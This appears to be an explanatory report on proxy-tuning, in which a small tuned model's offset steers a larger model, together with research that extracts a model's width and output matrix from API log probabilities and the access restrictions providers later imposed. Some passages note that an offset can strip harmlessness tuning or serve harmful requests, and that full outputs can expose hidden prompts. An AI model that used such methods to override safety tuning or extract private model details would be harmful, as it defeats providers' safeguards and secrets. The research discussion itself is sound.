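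If the program applies the formula to whole answers, it starts with A 82 per cent of the time, because the large model is much better at finishing that approach, and it gets 10 per cent of the answers wrong. If it applies the formula token by token, the offset on the first token is zero, so it has already committed to B in half the cases when it reaches the second token, and it gets 26 per cent of the answers wrong.

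The shortcut takes some account of what comes next. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, note that the implicit reward of a complete answer is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Using earlier theory, they show that the running total partway through an answer reflects how much reward the ideal small tuned model can expect by the end. Each token's offset therefore partly reflects what would follow if the small model continued the answer. In the example, the small model would do equally well after A or B, so the offset doesn't show that the large model wouldn't. Zhou and colleagues use the running total in a different method, in which the large model writes several candidate passages and the small pair is used to select among them.

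### What large-scale pre-training and tuning each contribute

Mitchell and colleagues wanted to know which abilities come from which stage of training, and their equation let them vary the scale of each stage separately. They used three families of open-weight models, all from 2023 or earlier:

- Llama 1, with base models of 7B and 65B and tuned versions called Vicuna at 7B and 33B, which other researchers had trained on conversations that users shared from ChatGPT.
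- Llama 2, with base and chat models at 7B and 70B.
- Falcon, with base and chat models at 7B and 180B.

For each family, they compared the small and large tuned models with two combinations. "Up-scaling" added a small model's tuning to a large base model, which is ordinary proxy-tuning. "Down-scaling" added a large model's tuning to a small base model. Nobody would do this in practice, because it requires the large tuned model, and running that model alone would take less compute.

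All the models answered 256 requests from a set of everyday conversations published by Anthropic and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer. To measure helpfulness, it estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the small tuned model's result was 0 and the large tuned model's was 1.

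Up-scaling mainly improved factual accuracy, and down-scaling mainly improved helpfulness. Averaged over the three families and both sets of questions, up-scaling gave nearly 70 per cent of the accuracy gain from using the large tuned model instead of the small one. It also made answers somewhat more helpful. The accuracy gain agrees with the trivia result for Llama 2, where the large model supplied the facts. Someone who wants dangerous information from a large base model probably cares more about accuracy than presentation, so a crude small model might be enough.

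The accuracy scores depend on GPT-4's judgement, which the researchers checked against paid human annotators. On 100 answers to ELI5 questions, GPT-4 and the annotators agreed only 61 per cent of the time about whether an answer contained any error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements closely and sided with GPT-4 in 77 per cent of them. That suggests GPT-4 was the better fact-checker, though the sample is small and the researchers were evaluating their own choice of judge. They ran no such check for helpfulness and relied on earlier studies of AI judges.

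### Choosing between helpful and harmless while the model runs

If tuning amounts to a reward, a program can mix two rewards. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B purely to be helpful and another purely to be harmless. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and treats the log ratio as the reward from the start. They then combined the two:

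$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{helpful}} + (1 - \lambda)\, r_{\text{harmless}}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the program applies only the helpful model's changes, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the harmless model's. The two sets of changes conflict on a request such as how to steal a neighbour's guitars, where a helpful answer is a harmful one. Developers normally fix the balance during tuning, but here the researchers could adjust it smoothly between the two extremes without retraining. Applying the mixture to the 70B base model instead of the 7B one gave more helpful answers for the same share of harmful ones.

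A hospital and a children's charity could use the same two small models at different settings. But whoever runs the program chooses $\lambda$, and setting it to 1 removes the harmlessness tuning altogether. The large model in this experiment was a base model with no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether an offset could override refusals already in a large model's weights.

### Speculative decoding

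Proxy-tuning normally runs three models for every token. Mitchell and colleagues recovered much of the lost time with speculative decoding, which other researchers had developed to speed up single large models. A language model has to write one token at a time, but it can check an existing passage in a single pass. It therefore saves time to have a small, fast model write a draft and use the large model only to check it.

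In their version, the 7B chat model drafts a block of tokens on its own. The 70B and 7B base models then process the whole block at once, and the program works out which token the combined prediction would have given at each position. It keeps the draft up to the first token that differs and starts a new draft from there. The final text is identical to what ordinary proxy-tuning would have produced.

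With blocks of eight tokens, speed rose from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second on the ELI5 questions and from 6.0 to 13.8 on the Anthropic conversations. Blocks of 16 were slower than blocks of eight because the program has to throw away more text when the draft goes wrong early. On ELI5, the combination was faster than the 70B chat model alone, which produced 9.3 tokens per second, although speculative decoding would speed up the 70B chat model too.

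The technique works because the small tuned model and the combination agree on most tokens. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, they differed sharply in only a couple of places, one of which was the number of calories. But the technique needs the large model's predictions at every position in a draft that another model wrote, and a service that returns scores only for its own output doesn't provide these.

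### When the small model's change does not fit

Transferring only what the small model learned seems better than copying the small model outright. In *Proxy OPD*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches by using a 1.7B model improved with reinforcement learning to train an 8B model, both from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In the standard approach, on-policy distillation, the 8B model writes answers and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the small tuned model.

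Fu and colleagues showed that standard distillation mixes what the small model learned in tuning with differences that already existed between the two models. Even if tuning had left the small model unchanged, distillation would still pull the large model towards it. They instead used the small model's log ratio as the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the 8B model's starting point. The 8B model then scored an average of 8.3 points higher in mathematics and 3.4 higher in code than with standard distillation.

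Ideally, this training produces a model that follows the proxy-tuning equation with an adjustable strength. Unlike proxy-tuning, it builds the change into the large model's weights, so only someone who holds those weights can use it. In a test with a 4B and an 8B model, it took about 15 per cent of the time needed for reinforcement learning directly on the 8B model, not counting the time to train the 4B model.

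Subtracting the small untuned model removes its general preferences from the offset. However, some of what a small model learns in tuning corrects its own faults, which a large model may not share. Suppose a small model is biased towards option B and gives it a probability of 0.9 on a two-option question where B is right. Tuning removes the bias and lowers that probability to 0.6, so the small model still chooses B. The large model never had the bias and gives B 0.7. Tuning multiplied the small model's probability for B by two-thirds and its probability for A by four. When the program applies those factors to the large model and rescales the results to sum to one, B falls to 0.28 and A rises to 0.72, so the combination chooses the wrong answer even though both models chose the right one.

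*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (ICLR 2026) reports that this kind of failure happens in practice. When the two models' pre-trained knowledge differs significantly, proxy-tuning can do worse than either the large model or the small tuned model alone.

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) found an example in a broader comparison in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*. They tested four pairs of models on 11 sets of questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one statement follows from another. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. CPT is consistent proxy tuning, which trains the small model as part of the combination.

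| Small and large model | Large, untuned | Small, fully tuned | Proxy-tuning | CPT | Large, fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B, versions 0.1 and 0.2 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B and 32B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 94.1 |

Plain proxy-tuning scored below the fully tuned small model in all four pairs. With Qwen3, it also scored below the untuned large model (14B). Compared with small models tuned using LoRA, which needs less compute than full tuning, proxy-tuning scored higher for Llama 2 and DeepSeek but lower for Mistral and Qwen3.

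The token-by-token shortcut cannot explain this result, because Xie and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for a single word or letter, and the shortcut is exact for one-token answers. Short answers also favour the small model, because thousands of training examples can teach it most of what the task requires. When the researchers cut the training sets to between 100 and 12,000 examples, the small model learned less and the large model's knowledge helped more. Proxy-tuning with Llama 2 then averaged 72.5 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for the fully tuned 7B model.

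Very unlikely tokens may also cause errors. If a small base model gives a token a probability of one in a million and a large base model gives it one in ten thousand, the combination makes the token 100 times more likely than the small tuned model does, even though both estimates may be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues tried removing the large model's influence on tokens that were not among the small tuned model's most likely choices. This filter helped only slightly at its mildest setting, reducing factual errors per answer from 0.300 to 0.289, and stricter settings raised them to about 0.35.

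### Training the small model for the combination

Consistent proxy tuning deals with the mismatch during training. In the two-option example, the combined answer was A, so training would raise the small model's score for B until the combined answer was correct. The small model therefore learns only the changes that the large model needs.

The *CPT* researchers used Llama 2 7B to steer the 13B base model on six sets of questions. Plain proxy-tuning averaged 70.6 per cent, no better than the tuned 7B model alone, and did worse than that model on three of the six sets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 50.2 per cent, below the untuned 13B model's 53.9. Consistent proxy tuning raised the average to 73.0 per cent and the ARC-Challenge score to 55.9, and it beat the tuned 7B model on all six sets. Tuning the 13B model directly with LoRA gave an average of 76.5 per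 cent. For image classifiers, the average over eight datasets rose from 77.2 to 78.4 per cent.

Xie and colleagues measured larger gains on newer models. Consistent proxy tuning scored 7.7 points higher than plain proxy-tuning for Qwen3 and 5.3 points higher for the DeepSeek pair, compared with 1.5 for Llama 2. It beat the fully tuned small model in three of the four pairs. The exception was Mistral, where the "large" model was a later version of the same size as the small one and may have contributed less.

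*CPT* also tested different weights for the large model's contribution. Accuracy was generally highest when the weight used in training was similar to the one used afterwards, so a user who trains a small model this way has less freedom to adjust the weight later.

This remedy requires the large model's scores for every training example. A user can collect them once and store them, because the large model doesn't change, but one of the training sets in Xie and colleagues' tests has nearly 393,000 examples. A hospital would also have to send its training records to whoever runs the large model, which may be what it hoped to avoid.

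Intermediate proxy tuning is for users in that position. It uses a third model, the intermediate, to guide the small model's training, and doesn't query the large model until the finished system is in use. On topic classification and question answering, it improved accuracy by up to 5 per cent over plain proxy-tuning. In language modelling, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, by up to 6 points.

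## GPT-3.5: a test on a proprietary model

Apart from GPT-3 Ada, the large models discussed so far had public weights, so researchers could read every logit. The claim that proxy-tuning can customise proprietary models rests mostly on one experiment with GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues had recommended the method for "potentially proprietary" models in an earlier abstract that did not mention this test.

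### Four letters and five log probabilities

This version of GPT-3.5 was reportedly trained on data up to September 2021, so it had little information about later events. Liu and colleagues tried to bring it up to date using Llama 2 7B. OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, the maximum given in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), and it couldn't continue a partial answer. The researchers therefore needed a task with one-token answers and chose multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer with A, B, C or D.

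Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) began collecting weekly news quizzes from CNN, USA Today and The Week for *RealTime QA*, which tests whether question-answering systems keep up with events. Liu and colleagues took 3,531 of these questions, dating from June 2022 to December 2023. They used Google to retrieve ten articles for each question, then continued pre-training Llama 2 7B on those articles. This gave them the small tuned model, and the original Llama 2 7B was the small untuned one.

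For each question, their program got the log probabilities of GPT-3.5's top five tokens, added the offset to those of the four letters, and chose the letter with the highest total. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 have different vocabularies, which would normally rule out proxy-tuning, but here the program only had to match four letters. The researchers excluded the 1.8 per cent of questions for which none of the letters was among the top five tokens.

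Suppose a quiz from October 2022 asks who has just become Britain's prime minister. The right answer is Rishi Sunak, but a model whose training data ends in 2021 would probably choose Boris Johnson. The probabilities below are invented.

| | A: Johnson | B: Truss | C: Sunak | D: Starmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Small untuned model | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
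| Small tuned model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Tuned divided by untuned | 0.71 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 plus offset | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Both GPT-3.5 and the small tuned model would answer "Johnson" on their own. But tuning on the news tripled the small model's probability for "Sunak", which is enough to change GPT-3.5's answer. A small model can therefore improve a large one even if it is wrong more often.

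### A gain of 2.3 points

| Model | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.4 |
| Llama 2 7B trained on the articles | 37.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-3.5 plus offset | 56.5 |

GPT-3.5 answered about 80 more questions correctly, a statistically significant improvement. This improvement is roughly a quarter of the 8.8 points the small model gained from the same articles.

GPT-3.5 did surprisingly well without any help. Kasai and colleagues estimate that about 12 per cent of their questions don't require recent information. One, for example, refers to Microsoft's recent retirement of Internet Explorer, but answering it only requires knowing when the browser first came out. If GPT-3.5 had answered all of those questions correctly and guessed the rest at random, it would have scored about 34 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that it did better because other questions had guessable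 answers, or because OpenAI had used more recent data when tuning the model to follow instructions.

The choice of articles favoured the method. Liu and colleagues call their small tuned model an "oracle" because they trained it only on articles relevant to the test. They say they did this to save computing power, and that a realistic version would use general web data from after 2021. Someone who trains a model in advance doesn't know what users will ask, so the relevant articles would be a tiny fraction of the training text, and the model might retain little of what they reported.

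On the other hand, the small model was weak at this task. Llama 2 7B started barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and training on news articles gave it no practice at multiple-choice questions. Even after training on articles retrieved for the test questions, it got nearly two-thirds of them wrong. A small model that was better at quizzes might have produced a more useful offset, so the method may be capable of gains larger than 2.3 points.

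A customer who wanted current answers would have had a better option in retrieval, where a program searches for relevant articles and adds them to the prompt. Kasai and colleagues tested this on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, by supplying the title and first two paragraphs of the top five news search results. Over a year of multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 44.9 per cent without the articles to 66.5 per cent with them. When GPT-3 had to write an answer without seeing any options, which requires only text-only access, exact matches rose from 15.3 to 34.6 per cent. The multiple-choice gain of 21.6 points is about nine times the gain in the GPT-3.5 test, although the two experiments used different models and questions and so aren't directly comparable. Retrieval can also legitimately use articles chosen for the question, because the program searches after the question arrives.

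Xie and colleagues later applied a related method to Qwen-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, and report that it remained highly effective. Their tasks also needed only a word or a letter as an answer.

### What a longer answer would cost

To steer a whole answer, the program would have to call the service once per token, each time sending the prompt and the answer so far. GPT-3.5's service didn't allow this, and a service that did would charge for all of that text on every call.

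If the prompt has $P$ tokens and the answer has $n$, the total input is

$$nP + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

For a 200-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the first call sends 200 tokens and the last sends 699. The table uses OpenAI's listed prices of $1.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens for the version of GPT-3.5 in the experiment.

| | One ordinary call | One call per token |
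|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 500 |
| Input tokens | 200 | 224,750 |
| Output tokens | 500 | 500 |
| Cost | $0.0013 | $0.338 |

Steering the answer would cost 260 times as much. A single answer would still be cheap, but a thousand would cost $338 instead of $1.30. The second term in the formula grows with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the length of an answer to 1,000 tokens would roughly triple the cost of each one, to $1.05. Some services discount repeated input, which would lower the bill but not the number of calls.

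The calls also take time, and they can't run in parallel because each one depends on the token chosen before it. At half a second per call, a 500-token answer would take more than four minutes. When a single ordinary call generates the whole answer, the server keeps its intermediate results for the earlier text and only processes the newest token at each step. Later methods reduce the number of calls, but standard proxy-tuning needs one for every token.

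Five log probabilities per token would be too few for ordinary writing, even with unlimited time and money, because the researchers can't know in advance which tokens matter. They would also be too few for the byte-level method Hayase and colleagues use to combine models with different vocabularies. OpenAI's older completions service, which the *DExperts* researchers had used to steer GPT-3 Ada, was more suitable because it continued any text it was given and returned more log probabilities. OpenAI labelled that service "legacy" in *GPT-4 API general availability* and said it had no plans to release new models there. It shut down Ada in January 2024 and, that September, the version of GPT-3.5 that Liu and colleagues had tested, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat either experiment exactly.

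### Base models and finished products

Liu and colleagues got their largest gains with base models, which rarely gave usable answers to open-ended requests by themselves. GPT-3.5 already followed instructions, so the offset could only add knowledge of the news. Most customers of commercial services also use models that already follow instructions. OpenAI did sell base models too, including *davinci-002*. According to OpenAI's page for the model, *davinci-002* had no training in following instructions, and most customers were better off with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. OpenAI scheduled it to shut down on 28 September 2026.

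Xie and colleagues tested plain proxy-tuning on the same set of tasks with a base model, Llama 2 13B, and with large Mistral, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models that had already been through post-training. It raised average accuracy by 29 points for Llama, 4.6 for Mistral and 8.2 for DeepSeek, and lowered it by 0.8 for Qwen3. The post-trained models had less room to improve because they started with higher scores, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since proxy-tuning closed 89 per cent of the gap between the untouched Llama model and a fully fine-tuned one, compared with 35 per cent for Mistral and 55 per cent for DeepSeek. Other differences between the model pairs may also have contributed.

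An offset can help a finished model more when it supplies something the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues steered three models across different vocabularies. All three had been tuned to follow instructions but not to reason at length, and the offset from a small reasoning model improved them all, one by 26 points.

When the large model already had that skill, the gains were small. Zhang and colleagues took a 32B model that DeepSeek had tuned for reasoning and added the changes that reinforcement learning had made to a 1.5B model. The large model's score rose from 45.8 to 47.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME problems and from 35.0 to 37.9 per cent on the 2025 problems. The small tuned model scored only 30.0 and 23.8 per cent alone, so again a weaker model improved a stronger one. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, and the researchers ran each problem eight times, so the 2024 gain was four more correct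 attempts out of 240. All of these experiments used the large model's full set of logits at every step.

The GPT-3.5 experiment also provides no evidence about safety training. The small model was trained on news articles, so its offset wasn't designed to change how often GPT-3.5 refuses, and quiz questions are unlikely to trigger a refusal. Overriding a refusal would also require steering more than a single letter.

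### The case for sharing probabilities

Liu and colleagues end their paper by encouraging companies to share their models' output probabilities "at a minimum". A company could then keep its weights private while customers adapted the model. The company wouldn't have to train or store a separate version for each customer, and customers could keep their training data and small models to themselves.

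Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, make the same case with a method that uses one small model instead of two. They multiply the small model's probabilities by the large model's and rescale the results to add up to one. They train only the small model, which learns to adjust the large model's probabilities to match examples of the writing the customer wants. Their motivating example is a company that needs product descriptions in its own style, which prompting may not capture, but doesn't want to upload its data to a fine-tuning service.

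They tested the method on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, both open-weight models that they treated as closed. They scored the output partly with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely a text's wording matches a human-written reference. When Llama wrote sentences using given everyday concepts, the method raised its score from 0.064 to 0.267, while putting three examples in the prompt gave no improvement. On Adidas product descriptions, the task closest to their motivating case, the method raised the score from 0.012 to 0.061. A small model trained on the descriptions scored 0.051 on its own, and the gap between 0.051 and 0.061 is well within the variation between runs.

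The privacy argument is weaker for the method from Hiranandani and colleagues than for plain proxy-tuning. Like consistent proxy tuning, their method requires customers to send their training texts to the provider. With plain proxy-tuning, the training data can stay private, but the provider still sees every request once the system is in use.

To support this kind of customisation, a provider would have to share scores for the whole vocabulary, not just the few probabilities OpenAI already shared for GPT-3.5, and let users continue partial answers. That access would work equally well for someone whose small model had been tuned to comply with harmful requests. The provider wouldn't see the offset that the small model adds to the scores, but it would see the answer, because every call includes the text so far. It could screen that text and stop responding, which the developer of an open-weight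 model can't do once people have downloaded it.

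## What commercial services reveal, and who can use these methods

In 2024, Liu and colleagues called for companies to share their models' probabilities. The same year, two groups of researchers showed that outsiders could use the few probabilities companies already shared to learn facts the companies wanted to keep secret. OpenAI and Google restricted access in response, and their services have since become less open in other ways. Anyone trying to apply proxy-tuning to a leading proprietary model in late 2026 has less access than the researchers who tried it on GPT-3.5 had.

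### How probabilities give away a model's width

A model's network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, which it multiplies by a matrix to get the logits:

$$z = W g$$

Here $g$ is the list, $W$ is the matrix and $z$ is the full set of logits. The list has $d$ numbers, so the matrix has $d$ columns and one row per token. The hidden dimension, or width, $d$ is usually far smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's first Llama models had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

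Because the same $d$ numbers determine every logit, the logits can't vary freely. Suppose a model has three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and a width of two. Its matrix might set the logit of "yes" to the first number, "no" to the second, and "maybe" to their sum. If the network condenses one text to (2, 1) and another to (-1, 4), the logits are 2, 1 and 3 for the first text and -1, 4 and 3 for the second. An outsider who saw only the logits could notice that the third is always the sum of the other two, and conclude that the model has a width of two.

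The same thing happens at full scale. In a model with a width of 4,096, the logits for each of the first 4,096 prompts can add a new direction, but the logits for every later prompt are a weighted sum of the earlier ones. Rounding errors blur this slightly, so researchers use singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to a set of data, and look for the point where the contributions drop sharply. Finlayson and colleagues proved that probabilities are restricted in the same way as logits, so the same test works on them.

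Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on six open-weight models whose widths were public. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five models, including a Llama model with 65 billion weights. For the smallest GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

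OpenAI's service returned only a few log probabilities, not full sets of logits, but it let customers apply logit bias. The researchers could work out the missing values by combining the two over many requests. They tested five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
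| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers estimated the cost of recovering the matrix for the newer models, published none of those weights, and deleted all the data afterwards. For Ada and Babbage, they recovered the matrix only up to an unknown linear transformation, so they could tell how the rows for different tokens relate to each other but not which internal numbers the network had used.

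A model's width can help estimate its overall size. Finlayson and colleagues published the estimate that OpenAI had asked the other group to withhold, though for a slightly later version of GPT-3.5. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs in February 2024 and found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. Since developers often choose powers of two, and errors in the data could only push the figure up, they guessed that the true width was 4,096. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they thought GPT-3.5 probably used about that many for each token. It could have had many more in total if, like many large models, it activated only some of its weights at a time. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650 on the width, and the more specific estimates assume that OpenAI followed common practice.

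The method recovers one layer of the model, which is not enough to make a working copy. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, because the operations between layers are not linear. They also found no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. But they were concerned that precise information about a commercial model had leaked through two settings that seemed harmless, and that someone might find a way to extract more. Full outputs can reveal a customer's secrets as well as a developer's. Finlayson and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used these outputs to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as the private instructions a company gives to its chatbot.

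### What OpenAI and Google changed

In a blog post with the same title, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues describe how they reported the problem. They thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They built a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. After the customary 90 days, Google changed its service, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and one at OpenAI.

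Both companies limited customers' use of log probabilities and logit bias in the same request. Carlini and colleagues had suggested this because their method costs about ten times as much without the combination. The companies were relying on that cost to discourage people, since the restriction doesn't stop the leak. In their experiments, Carlini and colleagues could still recover logits with logit bias and no log probabilities, and also when a service returned a single log probability and allowed only one small, fixed adjustment.

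OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, and customers have since been able to see log probabilities only for tokens that the model generates. Before that, they could also get log probabilities for a passage they sent, which would have suited the speculative decoding that Mitchell and colleagues used to speed up emulated fine-tuning.

The 2024 restriction harmed proxy-tuning less than it might seem. Liu and colleagues used only log probabilities in their GPT-3.5 test, so they could have run it under the new rules. The restriction mainly removed a way to get the full probability distribution, which was never practical for generating whole answers. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a service that returns five log probabilities per request, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that getting the full distribution for a single token would take about 25,000 requests. The estimate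 rose to 133,000 for OpenAI's service because it gave slightly different results for identical requests. Finlayson and colleagues also devised a shortcut that needs only about 800 requests per token after a large one-off effort, but a 500-token answer would still take 400,000.

Logit bias could in principle have been more useful to someone with a small tuned model, since OpenAI let customers adjust the logits of up to 300 tokens. A customer could have approximated proxy-tuning without reading any probabilities by requesting one token at a time and sending new biases with each request, as long as the service would continue a partial answer. Carlini and colleagues advised against simply abolishing logit bias, because people use it to control the form of a model's output and to imitate fine-tuning, and they cited Liu and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues.

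They also described defences that would restrict customers less. A company could add dummy columns to the matrix after training and feed them random noise, so that the model appears wider than it is. They made the smallest GPT-2 look like a model with a width of 1,024, with no material effect on its predictions. A company that only wanted to hide its model's width could therefore still share complete probabilities. Adding noise directly to the logits would also work, but the amount needed would risk making the model less useful. Anyone adding an offset would also be adding it to inaccurate scores.

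### The case for keeping access open

Finlayson and colleagues saw the same leak as a benefit to customers. The matrix in a model's last layer restricts its outputs to a particular set, which they call the model's image. Two models are very unlikely to have the same image, so it can serve as a signature. They demonstrated this with Pythia, a small open-weight model whose developers had published many versions saved during training. An output from one version fitted that version's image but not those of the versions saved just before and after it.

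A customer who can collect full outputs could use the signature to check whether a provider has changed its model without telling anyone, and to learn something about the change.

| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same image | No update |
| Different logits, same image | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left the last layer alone |
| Small, structured change in the image | An update made with LoRA |
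| Different image | Full fine-tuning |

This could matter to a hospital that has tested a model on its own cases and needs to know that it is still using the same one. The signature could also expose a company selling access to someone else's open-weight model in breach of its licence, even if the company has added a hidden prompt to disguise the model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that honest providers would benefit too, because they could prove which model they are serving.

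They concluded that these benefits outweigh the harm to companies. A competitor can't rebuild a model from its width. Their methods make it cheaper to copy a model or recover a prompt from outputs, but people could already do both. Carlini and colleagues largely agree that what leaks today has limited value, but they think companies should design their services on the assumption that someone will find a stronger attack.

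The auditing argument has some practical weaknesses. Finlayson and colleagues hadn't found an efficient way to detect LoRA updates and left that to future work. A company misusing an open-weight model can fine-tune it slightly to change the signature. A provider that wants to conceal an update can withdraw the access auditors need, as providers have since done for ordinary business reasons. A provider could instead give full outputs only to a few trusted auditors, as Charnock and colleagues propose for safety testers. Ordinary customers would then have to trust the auditors, but the provider wouldn't be giving its competitors the same information.

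OpenAI has offered customers a simpler check, a "system fingerprint" that accompanies a response and, according to its API reference, lets developers monitor changes to its servers. The fingerprint is much easier to use than a signature calculated from thousands of outputs, but OpenAI, the company being checked, issues it.

### What customers could get by late 2026

OpenAI still documents log probabilities and logit bias, but it has gradually stopped returning log probabilities from its strongest models. The change came with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that requesting log probabilities from GPT-5 (2025) produced an error message that reasoning models don't support them.

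Later models let customers turn reasoning off, which restored some access to log probabilities. Users in that thread found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five per position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, and any request for two or more caused a server error. GPT-5.4 later began to return 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. One user complained that OpenAI should either fix the feature or tell customers it was unavailable. The errors look more like neglect than policy, but access was too unreliable for a business to build a product on it.

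OpenAI's older models returned more logprobs. In another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that GPT-4.1 nano returned the full 20. OpenAI scheduled that model to shut down in October 2026, and plans to shut down the larger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

The rules are clearer for the GPT-6 family. Unless reasoning is off, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities, the temperature setting and a related setting that limits the choice of tokens. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna let developers turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so customers can't get log probabilities from either. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI added to its API in November 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

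In July 2025 Google promoted log probabilities as a feature of Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, but according to a later post on its developer forum, models in the Gemini 3 series no longer return them. A forum post is weaker evidence than a product manual, but this one describes the same trend as OpenAI's documentation.

Anthropic had less to withdraw. It did not offer logit bias during the period Carlini and colleagues studied, so their method didn't work on Claude. It offered prefill but withdrew it with Claude 4.6. The table lists these changes alongside the earlier cases.

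| Date | Model | What customers could get |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | OpenAI GPT-3 Ada | Top 100 log probabilities, and continuation of any text |
| 2023 | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Top 5 log probabilities, but no continuation of a partial answer |
| 2024 | Anthropic Claude 2.1 | Neither log probabilities nor logit bias |
| From April 2025 | OpenAI GPT-4.1 nano | Top 20 log probabilities |
| July 2025 | Google Gemini on Vertex AI | Log probabilities |
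| After July 2025 | Google Gemini 3 series | No log probabilities, according to a forum post |
| 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Between 1 and 20 log probabilities with reasoning off, with frequent errors |
| 2026 | Anthropic Claude 4.6 and later | No prefill |
| November 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Log probabilities only with reasoning off |
| November 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No log probabilities |

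### Why companies share less

The companies have explained only part of this. The restrictions of March 2024 were a direct response to the leak that Carlini and colleagues had reported. In its earlier technical report on GPT-4, which Carlini and colleagues quote, OpenAI attributed its silence about the model's size and design to "the competitive landscape" and to safety. But OpenAI doesn't explain in its GPT-6 guide why log probabilities are incompatible with reasoning, and it gave no reason in the error message that GPT-5 users received.

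Outside researchers, including Finlayson and colleagues, have suggested that companies want to make distillation harder. Probabilities help someone train a copy because they contain much more information than text. If a model gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, a competitor who sees only the text gets one word, while one who sees the probabilities learns how likely each of the three was.

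OpenAI also encrypts the reasoning that GPT-5.6 returns to customers who don't want the company to store their requests, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*. Customers can send the encrypted text back so that the model can continue its reasoning, but they can't read it. Readable reasoning would be very useful to a competitor training its own reasoning model, so encryption fits the distillation explanation, though it could equally serve to hide mistakes or harmful content in the reasoning.

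OpenAI still returns log probabilities from Terra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna when reasoning is off, which would be odd if distillation were its only concern. Perhaps it worries less about those models, or thinks that answers written without reasoning are less worth copying. The reason may also be technical, since a model that has reasoned for several pages has often settled on its answer, and the probabilities of the final words may reveal little about how sure it was. OpenAI withdrew temperature on the same terms, which suggests a broader decision to stop customers adjusting how reasoning models choose their tokens. But that change could also have been meant to protect the models, because Carlini and colleagues had warned that settings such as temperature could leak logits too.

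Withholding probabilities doesn't prevent distillation, because anyone can train a model on another model's text. OpenAI has itself sold a distillation product, for which it can store customers' outputs at their request. Carlini and colleagues left open whether extracting a model's weights through its probabilities is a greater threat than copying its behaviour through its text. They also doubted that companies could hide logits completely in the long run, since customers want them and there may be other ways to work them out.

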